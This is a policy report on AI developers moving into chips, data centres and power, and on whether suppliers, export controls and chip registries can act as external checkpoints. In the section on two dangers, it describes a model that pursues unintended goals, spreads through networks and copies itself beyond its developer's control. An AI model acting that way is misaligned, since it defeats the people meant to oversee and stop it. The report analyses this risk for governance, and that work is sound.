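# AI developers moving into chips, energy and robotics, and what this means for external oversight

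## The physical inputs of AI and the outsiders who control them

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, needs specialised chips, a building to house and cool them, and a steady supply of electricity. To move objects, it also needs a robot. These layers of hardware make up the physical stack. For a long time, AI developers got most of it from others. They bought chips from one firm, rented data centres from another and left electricity to the local utility. But the largest developers now design chips, invest in power plants and build robots.

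The change matters for safety because a supplier can, in principle, refuse to supply. If a developer owns its chips and generators, the argument goes, nobody outside the company can interrupt unsafe autonomous operation. Unsafe autonomous operation means an AI system acting without effective human direction in ways that cause or risk serious harm, whether its developer permits this or has lost control of it. The argument assumes, though this is far from obvious, that suppliers were external checkpoints to begin with, meaning points where a party independent of the developer can see what is happening and delay, limit or stop it.

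### One request, from the chatbot to the power supply

When someone asks Claude, the chatbot of the American developer Anthropic, to summarise a letter, the text travels over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs on accelerators, chips built to train or run AI models. Anthropic partly chooses which accelerators to use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that the company published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia and AMD sell their GPUs on the open market. Trainium and the TPU are custom chips, which a company designs, or has others design, for its own workloads.

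The chip designer is the first outsider. Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI, according to *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a paper the OECD prepared for competition authorities in late 2025. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, and it has very little choice of which one to use. The leadership of the Taiwanese foundry TSMC put its share at 99% of the world's AI accelerators in 2024. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest circuits.

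Finished accelerators go into data centres, and the company that rents out their capacity is called the compute provider. This is usually a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold over 60% of the world cloud market. A Claude user's request might also run on Nvidia chips owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029.

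Data centres also depend on the electricity supply. The industry often measures a data centre by its power in megawatts, and the OECD cites British evidence that energy is the largest part of the cost of running one. It also notes that energy networks may be natural monopolies locally, so a developer may have only one utility to ask for a grid connection in a given place. Responsibility for regulating these inputs is divided. Export officials deal with chips, competition authorities with mergers and market power, and local and energy authorities with the permits and power allocation that a large site needs.

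None of these outsiders normally sees what a developer's model is doing. The foundry knows the chip design and the order, and the utility knows how much power is being used. The compute provider is closest to the model, but it can know that a customer's machines are busy without knowing what the model is doing on them.

### Degrees of vertical integration

Vertical integration means that a company takes control of stages of production it used to leave to suppliers, by building the capacity itself, acquiring a supplier or signing long-term contracts. Much of the integration in AI is looser than a merger. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) examined the relationships between 25 leading companies, 300 pairs in all, and found mainly strategic partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, a pattern Aguirre calls "quasi-vertical integration".

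The loosest form is the long contract. Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, and some of its agreements last as long as 20 years. Such a contract reserves capacity, but someone else keeps the machines and controls access to the building. Even Anthropic Direct, the company's new programme for setting up its own data centres, relies on leases. According to Forlini, outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

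A developer goes further with co-design, working out a chip's architecture with an established chip company and then having a foundry make it. In 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the chip company Broadcom agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. Their chip Jalapeño should enter service from late 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic为什么都开始自己造芯片？* (2026).

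Financing brings control, and both buyers and suppliers provide it. A buyer can pay for a supplier's expansion and get a claim on the output without owning the factory. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reports that Nvidia has made this kind of deal, worth billions of dollars, with six suppliers of chip substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. The extra supply is due from 2027 through 2028. Suppliers also finance their customers. Anthropic may receive up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

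The furthest a developer can go is to own its inputs. Google designs its own TPUs, runs its own data centres and undersea cables, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and phones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long supply agreements with them, and Musk's AI company xAI has put gas turbines beside its data centres. But a company that owns one layer may still depend on outsiders for the next, and Google still needs a foundry to make its TPUs.

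Shortage is one reason developers are moving into chips and energy. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated production capacity could fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs in 2027. However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Electricity may limit developers more than chips do. *The New Standard Oil* (Blakeley, 2026) cites an estimate by Morgan Stanley analysts, who expect the United States to be 30–40% short of the power its data centres need by 2028 if current trends continue.

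Another motive is cost. Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales as gross margin, and a developer with its own chip can hope to save some of that. It can also hope to save electricity, since a chip designed for one kind of work can do that work more efficiently. Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, so small savings per calculation add up. A third motive is speed. Data centres take years to build and connect, and chip factories take longer, so a developer that controls more of the process spends less time waiting for other companies. Aguirre adds secrecy, a motive that bears directly on oversight, but offers it as a hypothesis still to be tested.

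### Four properties that make computing power governable

The case for using hardware to oversee AI predates developers' current move into chips, energy and robotics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compared the inputs a developer needs: data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are released or leaked. Compute is physical, and the paper argues that four properties make it easier to govern.

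Large AI data centres are detectable because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and large data centres can cover the area of several football fields. OpenAI's plan with Broadcom involves 400 times as much power, presumably spread over many sites, so detection has if anything become easier since 2024. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. More importantly, finding the building does not reveal which models run there. The owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which would clearly intrude on customers' privacy.

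Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses one can generally stop others from using it, in the crudest case by unplugging the network cable or power supply. Ideas are not excludable in this way; for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and rate of communication with other chips. An outsider can use these figures to estimate what a cluster could train, but not to tell whether it is training AI or running a weather model.

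Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, so a government that wants to act has few companies to deal with. This is the most dated part of the 2024 account by Sastry and colleagues, which put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. The OECD's later figure is over 80%, though the two may not measure quite the same thing, and neither reflects the shift to custom chips. A developer that can move work among four kinds of accelerator depends less on any one chip designer, but almost as much on the manufacturer TSMC.

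A data centre is as large and uses as much electricity whether a developer owns it or rents it, but a developer that moves from renting to owning takes over from its compute provider the ability to switch the machines off. Vertical integration may also make chips harder to count. When one company buys chips from another, there is an invoice and often a public announcement, but when a company supplies itself there may be neither. Aguirre raises this as an open question, suggesting that integration could make it harder to enforce rules on reporting key inputs while leaving companies better placed to meet strict privacy and cybersecurity standards.

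### When an outsider counts as a checkpoint

The four properties describe the hardware, but whether anybody uses them to stop something dangerous depends on the outsider. To be a working checkpoint, an outsider must be able to see the relevant activity, be able to stop or at least slow it, and have a reason or duty to do so. It must also be independent of the developer, because a supplier whose success depends on its customer's is poorly placed to refuse that customer.

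A company that sells accelerators knows how many chips it shipped and who bought them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, closely watches how the company allocates chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. But sales are the wrong thing to monitor, because shipping records don't show how the chips are used. The buyer may rent them to a developer, who may use them for a harmless model one month and a dangerous one the next.

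The seller's power to stop anything is also limited. It can refuse the next order, which hurts the buyer in a shortage, though slowly. It no longer controls chips it has delivered, unless they contain some special feature. It has little commercial reason to act, because it makes its money by selling chips. Export controls oblige it to care where its chips go, but not how models behave. Its independence is also doubtful. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and it has promised to buy, through 2032, any capacity that the compute provider CoreWeave cannot sell, as the OECD records.

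The seller's records can still be useful, because another outsider may have the power to act on them. A regulator with a legal duty, for example, could use the shipping data to decide where to inspect. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips along these lines, though they present it as an illustration and disagree among themselves about which such measures are desirable.

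Independence is harder to judge when companies deal with each other in several roles at once. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. A competitor might welcome an excuse to cut Anthropic off, while an investor would have strong reason not to, and neither motive depends on whether a model is safe. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026) records a concern among competition authorities that minority stakes between companies could weaken competition. Such stakes could plausibly also make a supplier less willing to refuse service.

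In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that these suppliers may learn how the company runs and how much computing it needs, and could use that knowledge to compete with it. Anthropic treats this as a commercial risk and one reason to rely on them less. But the same knowledge could be a starting point for oversight, because it might help cloud companies notice something going wrong.

### Two dangers

A checkpoint can be useful against one kind of unsafe autonomous operation and nearly useless against another. In one kind, the developer itself runs a system that well-informed outsiders would have stopped. It may do so because a competitor is close behind and the warning signs look tolerable from inside the company. All four conditions matter in this case, independence most of all, because the developer will not ask anyone to intervene and may try to keep others from finding out.

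In the other case, the system acts against its own developer. Sastry and colleagues describe how a future model might pursue unintended goals and spread through computer networks like a worm. They add that this could happen while the model is used only within the company that made it, and might be worse there because the model could more easily reach private code and its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic acknowledges the general worry, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

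If an AI system acts against its developer, the developer and outsiders both want to stop it. Owning the hardware may then help, because staff can cut the power without first persuading a cloud company or a utility. Outsiders are more likely to help by spotting problems the developer misses. Sastry and colleagues suggest that monitoring energy and computing use could expose hackers who have taken over someone's machines, and the same monitoring might reveal a model using computing capacity that nobody gave it. Even a utility that is not commercially independent of the developer could pass on such a warning.

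On-site generators move the ability to cut the power from the utility to the developer. If the developer is reckless, this removes an outside check, provided the utility would ever have known enough to use it. But if the AI system is out of control, the developer's staff have a strong reason to cut the power, so long as they notice in time.

Neither switch can stop a copy of a model that has already been moved out of the data center. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips. They also consider it extremely difficult to find out which computers such a copy is using. The outsiders who matter then are the owners of those computers, who may have no dealings with the developer.

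## Custom AI chips and the suppliers they still need

When OpenAI presented its first custom chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026, the company's head of hardware, Richard Ho, said that it "gives OpenAI full stack control". Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) quotes Ho but also notes that OpenAI did only the core design, while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. TSMC manufactures the chip, another company makes its memory, and the electronics company Celestica helps build the racks, which also contain AMD processors. Jalapeño lets OpenAI buy fewer accelerators from Nvidia, which is commercially valuable, but "full stack control" overstates OpenAI's independence from its suppliers.

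### Architecture and physical implementation

Work on a chip begins with its architecture, the plan for what it should do well and how its calculating circuits, memory and connections fit together. OpenAI wanted its chip, Jalapeño, for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Jalapeño does not do training, the process that produces the model.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the two main phases of inference. The system first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at a speed limited mostly by how fast the memory can deliver data. A chip that is excellent at one phase can therefore lose its advantage in the other.

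Some operators deal with this by giving each phase its own group of chips. According to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI decided against this because the mix of long prompts and long answers changes through the day. With a fixed split, one group of chips can stand idle while requests queue for the other. OpenAI instead made one chip for both phases and gave each group of cores its own slice of nearby memory, to try to move data as little as possible. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the design in the same broad family as Google's TPU, because the model's weights stay in place in a grid of circuits while the data streams through.

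Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock. They simulate and test this code at length, since a mistake that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months. During physical implementation, they turn the code into a layout that sets where every circuit and wire goes, and check that signals will arrive on time and that the chip won't use too much power.

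OpenAI relied on Broadcom for this step and for the networking technology, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced the chip. Broadcom has done similar work for other companies for more than a decade. Its projects include Meta's MTIA accelerator and Google's TPUs, the latter in a relationship that runs until 2031, according to the website Live in the Future. Each project adds to Broadcom's stock of tested circuits, which can be reused for the next customer. A developer that wanted to drop Broadcom would have to build a similar stock or find another firm that has one.

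The design phase ends with the tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan and colleagues date Jalapeño's tape-out to November 2025 and say it covered both the processor and the complete package, in which the processor sits beside its memory.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI says Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip made for a specific use. Shan and colleagues put it at about 16 months. Both figures can be right because they have different starting points.

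OpenAI presented the details in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an engineering conference. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months that OpenAI advertises ran from the first RTL code, which would put the start in early 2025. But OpenAI's timeline showed an architecture concept in late 2024, and Shan and colleagues start their account in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. So about seven months of recruiting and planning came before the advertised nine. In *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, a podcast interview with Ho, Lorica (2026) also mentions hearing a figure of 19 months, but doesn't say where that count begins.

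HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says that a high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, and compares this with OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño. But the nine months are counted from a later starting point. Measured from concept, Jalapeño took about a year, which is still very fast.

OpenAI's announcement also described the chip as going "from design to production in nine months", which is misleading because a tape-out yields only samples. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* lists the steps that follow: testing the silicon, raising the share of chips that work, fitting them into complete systems and maturing the software. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, more than three years after the first hires. Outsiders therefore had far longer than nine months to find out that OpenAI was about to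 run models on its own hardware.

OpenAI credits its own models with part of the speed. Engineers used them to explore possible designs and to shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, which let them make major changes up to the day they froze the code. The models also helped to reduce the area of the circuits, by 10% for the unit that multiplies matrices and 8% for another type of calculating unit, according to OpenAI figures that Shan and colleagues report. OpenAI also reported gains in speed and power, but did not make clear under what conditions it had measured them. These figures don't measure how many months the models saved. Ho has cautioned, in remarks that Futurum Group quotes, that using AI agents on hardware is "a lot less straightforward" than having them write and test software. Shan and colleagues also attribute the pace to money, pragmatic decisions and a very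 good team.

The models' contribution to programming the finished chip is easier to see. A new chip needs kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations, and a shortage of good kernels for other chips has long been a reason to stay with Nvidia. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get three models running at high speed on Jalapeño within two months, although it had not originally planned to run them on that chip. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. If other developers can do the same, Nvidia's large collection of existing software will protect it less from competitors.

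### Fabrication, memory and racks

Jalapeño's main piece of silicon, or die, is about as large as a factory can print in a single exposure. TSMC makes it with N3P, one of its 3-nanometre processes, and uses a related process for a smaller die that handles communication with other chips. OpenAI has to return to TSMC for every revision. By August 2026 a second version of Jalapeño was already in the factory, and Shan and colleagues expect it to do about 25% more work per watt than the first.

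The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Jalapeño has 216 gibibytes of the latest generation, HBM4, and can read 15.4 terabytes from it per second. Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, so there are few alternatives. OpenAI is unusually dependent on these suppliers because it designed the architecture to get the most out of fast memory, and would lose much of the benefit if it switched to something slower.

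Packaging joins the processor and memory. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, both sit on a shared base with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. A developer with its own chip may have to compete for this kind of packaging capacity with Nvidia, which has been reserving it through the supplier deals that Uko described.

The chips then go onto boards and into racks, a step OpenAI worked on with Celestica. Each rack holds 128 Jalapeños, in 16 trays of eight. A second rack next to it holds the general-purpose processors that direct them, supplied by AMD, which also sells its own accelerators. Broadcom's Tomahawk switches connect the chips within a rack and link up to 16 racks into one system of 2,048 chips. Each pair of racks uses roughly 160 kilowatts. If any one of these suppliers failed to deliver, OpenAI could be left with finished accelerators it couldn't use.

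Something similar happened at an earlier stage. In 2025 Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI wanted more computing power, and sooner, than Broadcom could deliver, and that the planned launch had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. So a supplier can slow a developer down, though in this case the reason was limited capacity and did not depend on Broadcom's view of the safety of OpenAI's models.

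### The August 2026 benchmarks

A custom chip reduces a developer's dependence on Nvidia only if it is good enough to use. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. It used three models that anyone can download, including its own GPT-OSS 120B and the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The comparison systems used Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 accelerators. To compare efficiency, OpenAI divided the results by each chip's official power rating (700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300).

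| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt (Jalapeño / Nvidia) | Shortest time for a whole request (Jalapeño / Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s |

Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work for the same rated power at its peak. OpenAI also published a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1, but that compares Jalapeño with the GB300 at the GB300's fastest setting, about 169 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, the Nvidia system loses nearly all its efficiency. The result shows that Jalapeño is very good at quick responses, but a company serving millions of ordinary requests would not run its Nvidia chips that way.

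The main comparison also left out multi-token prediction, which Nvidia's customers can use. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the GB300 used it and Jalapeño did not, OpenAI's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrank to about 1.5 times the peak efficiency and 2.2 times the speed. This second comparison is arguably unfair to OpenAI, which expects a large gain once Jalapeño uses the technique too.

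A more serious objection is that Blackwell is the wrong comparison. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* points out that OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer platform. Shan and colleagues agree that Rubin is the right comparison, since it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and had begun shipping while Jalapeño existed only as samples. Using the Rubin results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July 2026, they found Jalapeño ahead on tokens per megawatt but about equal on tokens per dollar. The Rubin system had the advantage of multi-token prediction, which Jalapeño did not use.

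Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that Jalapeño's answers were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the analysts did not run the full set of tests. They also have not seen the chip tested on the long, many-step work of AI agents, which they consider harder than single exchanges of this length. Jalapeño looks like a real alternative to Nvidia's chips for inference, and how much it changes OpenAI's position now depends mostly on how many OpenAI can get.

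### Where the chips will go

OpenAI (2025) announced a 10-gigawatt agreement with Broadcom, with the first racks scheduled for the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. Tom's Hardware gives an all-in figure of about 1.18 kilowatts per chip, so 10 gigawatts would power more than eight million Jalapeño chips, though later generations will presumably make up much of the total. OpenAI plans to install a limited number of them by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues describe 100 megawatts, or some 85,000 chips, as the next goal.

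In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reported that OpenAI was discussing putting about 300 megawatts of the chips, roughly a quarter of a million, in a larger data centre it would lease from SB Energy. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and major investor in OpenAI, owns most of SB Energy. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) adds that SB Energy was negotiating to borrow billions of dollars for the building, at an interest rate one source put in the high teens, and that OpenAI was discussing other sites.

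Even with its own chip, OpenAI would still depend on a landlord that relies on lenders. The high interest rate suggests that the lenders see considerable risk. They could hold up the project by refusing the loan, but their concern is whether they will be repaid. SB Energy is hardly independent of OpenAI either, given who owns it.

### Running models without training them

OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train models, which is the chip's most important limitation. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* concludes that the company remains highly dependent on Nvidia, among others. OpenAI has said it is considering its own training chips, but for now it plans to keep using accelerators from Nvidia and other partners for both training and running models. TechInsights mentions a partnership with Nvidia that may account for up to $600 billion of computing by 2030. Nvidia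 has also agreed to back as much as $105 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware, so Nvidia would have a lot to lose if it cut OpenAI off.

If it did so anyway, OpenAI would struggle to train its next large model, but with enough Jalapeños it could keep running its existing ones. That is awkward for oversight, because unsafe autonomous operation happens while a model is running. Custom inference chips weaken Nvidia's hold over that stage and leave its hold over training mostly intact.

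Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common part of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and developers adjust it according to the results. Producing those attempts is inference, so a chip like Jalapeño could in principle do it.

### Chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Google is the developer best placed to do without Nvidia, because its TPUs include chips for training as well as inference. It still uses Nvidia's processors alongside them, and it works with Broadcom on the TPU. Google is also a supplier, since Anthropic runs Claude partly on TPUs.

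Amazon is in a similar position with Trainium, another chip Anthropic relies on. Shan and colleagues count the TPU and Trainium as the established custom programmes, although they expect Jalapeño to get HBM4 memory before either. Whether a custom chip removes the dependence on an outside company depends on who is using it. Anthropic, for example, relies on other companies for both the TPU and Trainium.

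Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA have made less progress. Shan and colleagues write that neither programme has got off the ground, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. This probably refers to volume, because Axios names Microsoft among the companies that already use their own chips alongside Nvidia's. Microsoft is also due to house some of OpenAI's Jalapeños. Both companies have plenty of money, so their difficulties suggest that money alone isn't enough to end a developer's dependence on Nvidia.

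Anthropic has only just begun work on a custom chip. In July 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) described early discussions in which Anthropic had not committed to a design. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to design chips in-house. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the chip is for inference, like Jalapeño, and that Samsung may manufacture it.

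Samsung would be an unusual choice because nearly everyone else depends on TSMC. A second foundry would give Anthropic an alternative if TSMC had no capacity or refused an order. But Anthropic would still depend on ASML, whose machines Samsung also needs.

### Terafab and the attempt to own a factory

These companies send their designs to someone else's factory. OpenAI considered building its own factory but dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI to build its first AI chip with Broadcom and TSMC*. The exception is Terafab, a project in Texas by SpaceX and Tesla, two of Elon Musk's companies. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) says the project is meant to secure computing capacity for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

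SpaceX wants Terafab to be the largest chip factory in the world, according to *5 Questions About SpaceX's Computer Chip Ambitions* (Miley, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the manufacturing space at 100 million square feet, about nine square kilometres, and the initial investment at $16.8 billion. That is less than a third of the $55 billion that *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) gives for the project.

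Running the factory may be harder than paying for it. A modern chip goes through hundreds of delicate steps, and a factory can spend years learning to get enough working chips out of each wafer. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run a leading-edge chip factory, so they have looked to Intel, which has that experience. Zafar reports that Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel running factories in Arizona, has moved to Austin to lead the effort. The target is volume production in the third quarter of 2028, and Musk has expressed doubts about the project. In October 2026, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described the facility as proposed.

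If Terafab works, it will remove a supplier that could tell regulators how many chips were made. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, so there will be no sales records for the finished chip, but Broadcom, TSMC and the memory maker will each know roughly how many OpenAI has ordered. This partly answers Aguirre's worry that integration could hide key inputs from regulators. A company that manufactured its own chips would keep most of that information to itself. Outsiders could still count the machines it bought from ASML and estimate the factory's capacity, but that would be a much rougher guide to how many chips it made.

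### Which outsiders remain

The remaining suppliers differ in how hard they would be to replace. For the most advanced chips, there is no substitute for ASML and there are very few for TSMC. A developer could probably replace Broadcom or Celestica, but it might lose a generation of chips by doing so. OpenAI needs Nvidia for training but could gradually do without it for much of its inference.

As external checkpoints, all of these suppliers have the same weakness as the chip seller, which is that they can't control what they have already delivered. If TSMC refused to supply a developer, it would severely disrupt the developer's plans for the following year but wouldn't stop a dangerous system that was already running. Every company in the table also depends on ASML, in most cases through its foundry.

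| Company and chip | Steps it controls | Outside firms it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | Architecture, core design, software | Broadcom, TSMC, a memory maker (probably Samsung), Celestica, AMD; Nvidia for training |
| Google, TPU | Architecture, software, its own data centres | Broadcom, a foundry, memory makers |
| Amazon, Trainium | Chip design, software, its own data centres | A foundry, memory makers; Nvidia for part of its computing |
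| Microsoft, Maia | Chip design, software, its own data centres | A foundry, memory makers; Nvidia for part of its computing |
| Meta, MTIA | Architecture, software | Broadcom, a foundry, memory makers; other chip sellers while its own volumes are small |
| Anthropic, planned inference chip | Part of the design | A co-design partner, a foundry (reportedly Samsung), memory makers; Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD for its present chips |
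| SpaceX and Tesla, Terafab | Fabrication, if the factory succeeds | ASML and other equipment makers; existing foundries until the factory is running |

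## Chip sales, export rules and chip security features as points of control

A chip supplier can't recall an accelerator that is already running, but it usually knows who bought it. Nvidia now also requires smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it supplies any chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule.

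This brings Nvidia closer to being an external checkpoint. It can learn who will rent the chips as well as who is buying them, and its refusal to sell would harm a customer when chips are scarce. But the new questions follow from American export rules, which give Nvidia a reason to find out whether the tenant is Chinese. They would presumably not stop an American developer that was about to do something reckless.

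### Sales records when nobody sells the chip

When a developer has its own chip made, there is no chip sale to record, but its suppliers can each count part of the production. The foundry knows how many wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) it has processed for that design. The packaging firm knows how many processors it has joined to their memory, which is probably the best single count because most faulty dies have been screened out by then. The memory maker knows how much it delivered, and the rack builder knows how many racks it shipped and usually where they went. The roughly 85,000 Jalapeño chips that OpenAI is aiming for next would fill about 660 racks, which Celestica, the rack builder, could easily count.

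These firms have no particular reason to compare figures and normally owe their customer confidentiality, so a regulator would have to ask them for the numbers. The chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would be one way to collect them. But a registry that relied on sellers to report each change of ownership would miss chips that never change owner. For custom chips, the foundry or the packaging firm would have to make the first entry before the developer takes delivery.

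On the other hand, chips that a developer keeps for its own use are less likely to be diverted. Nvidia's accelerators often pass through server makers, resellers and neoclouds before reaching the user. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. OpenAI doesn't sell its Jalapeño chip, so one found in an unrelated company's data centre would immediately look suspicious.

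Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of its TPU chips across all its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google may therefore have a better register of its own chips than Nvidia has of the ones it sold, but the register belongs to Google, which is a problem for external oversight.

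### How the United States decides which chips need a licence

An export licence gives a government more control than a sales record, because the government can use it to stop a shipment before it leaves. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence, starting with their performance, which it measures mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Under the October 2023 BIS rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it packs enough performance into a small area.

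Only some shipments of chips in that category need a licence, depending on where the chip is going, where the recipient and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters, and what the recipient will do with the chip. A shipment to China needs a licence, and so does one to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company. Who designed the chip makes no difference, so a TPU or a Trainium that scores above the line is in the same category as an Nvidia GPU.

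BIS changed much of this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS sees a higher risk of chips being diverted from those countries. The rule also narrows a gap that dates from 2009, when BIS advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Until now, a data centre abroad could let Chinese customers use chips that required a licence to ship to them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

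An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so some details may still change.

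The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and extended export controls to some model weights. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### What a foundry has to check

Custom chips are harder for exporters to identify than well-known products like Nvidia's H100. When an unfamiliar company submits a design for a large, advanced chip, the foundry may not know what the chip is for or who is behind the order. TSMC made chips for the Chinese company Sophgo that turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that Huawei allegedly obtained more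 than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

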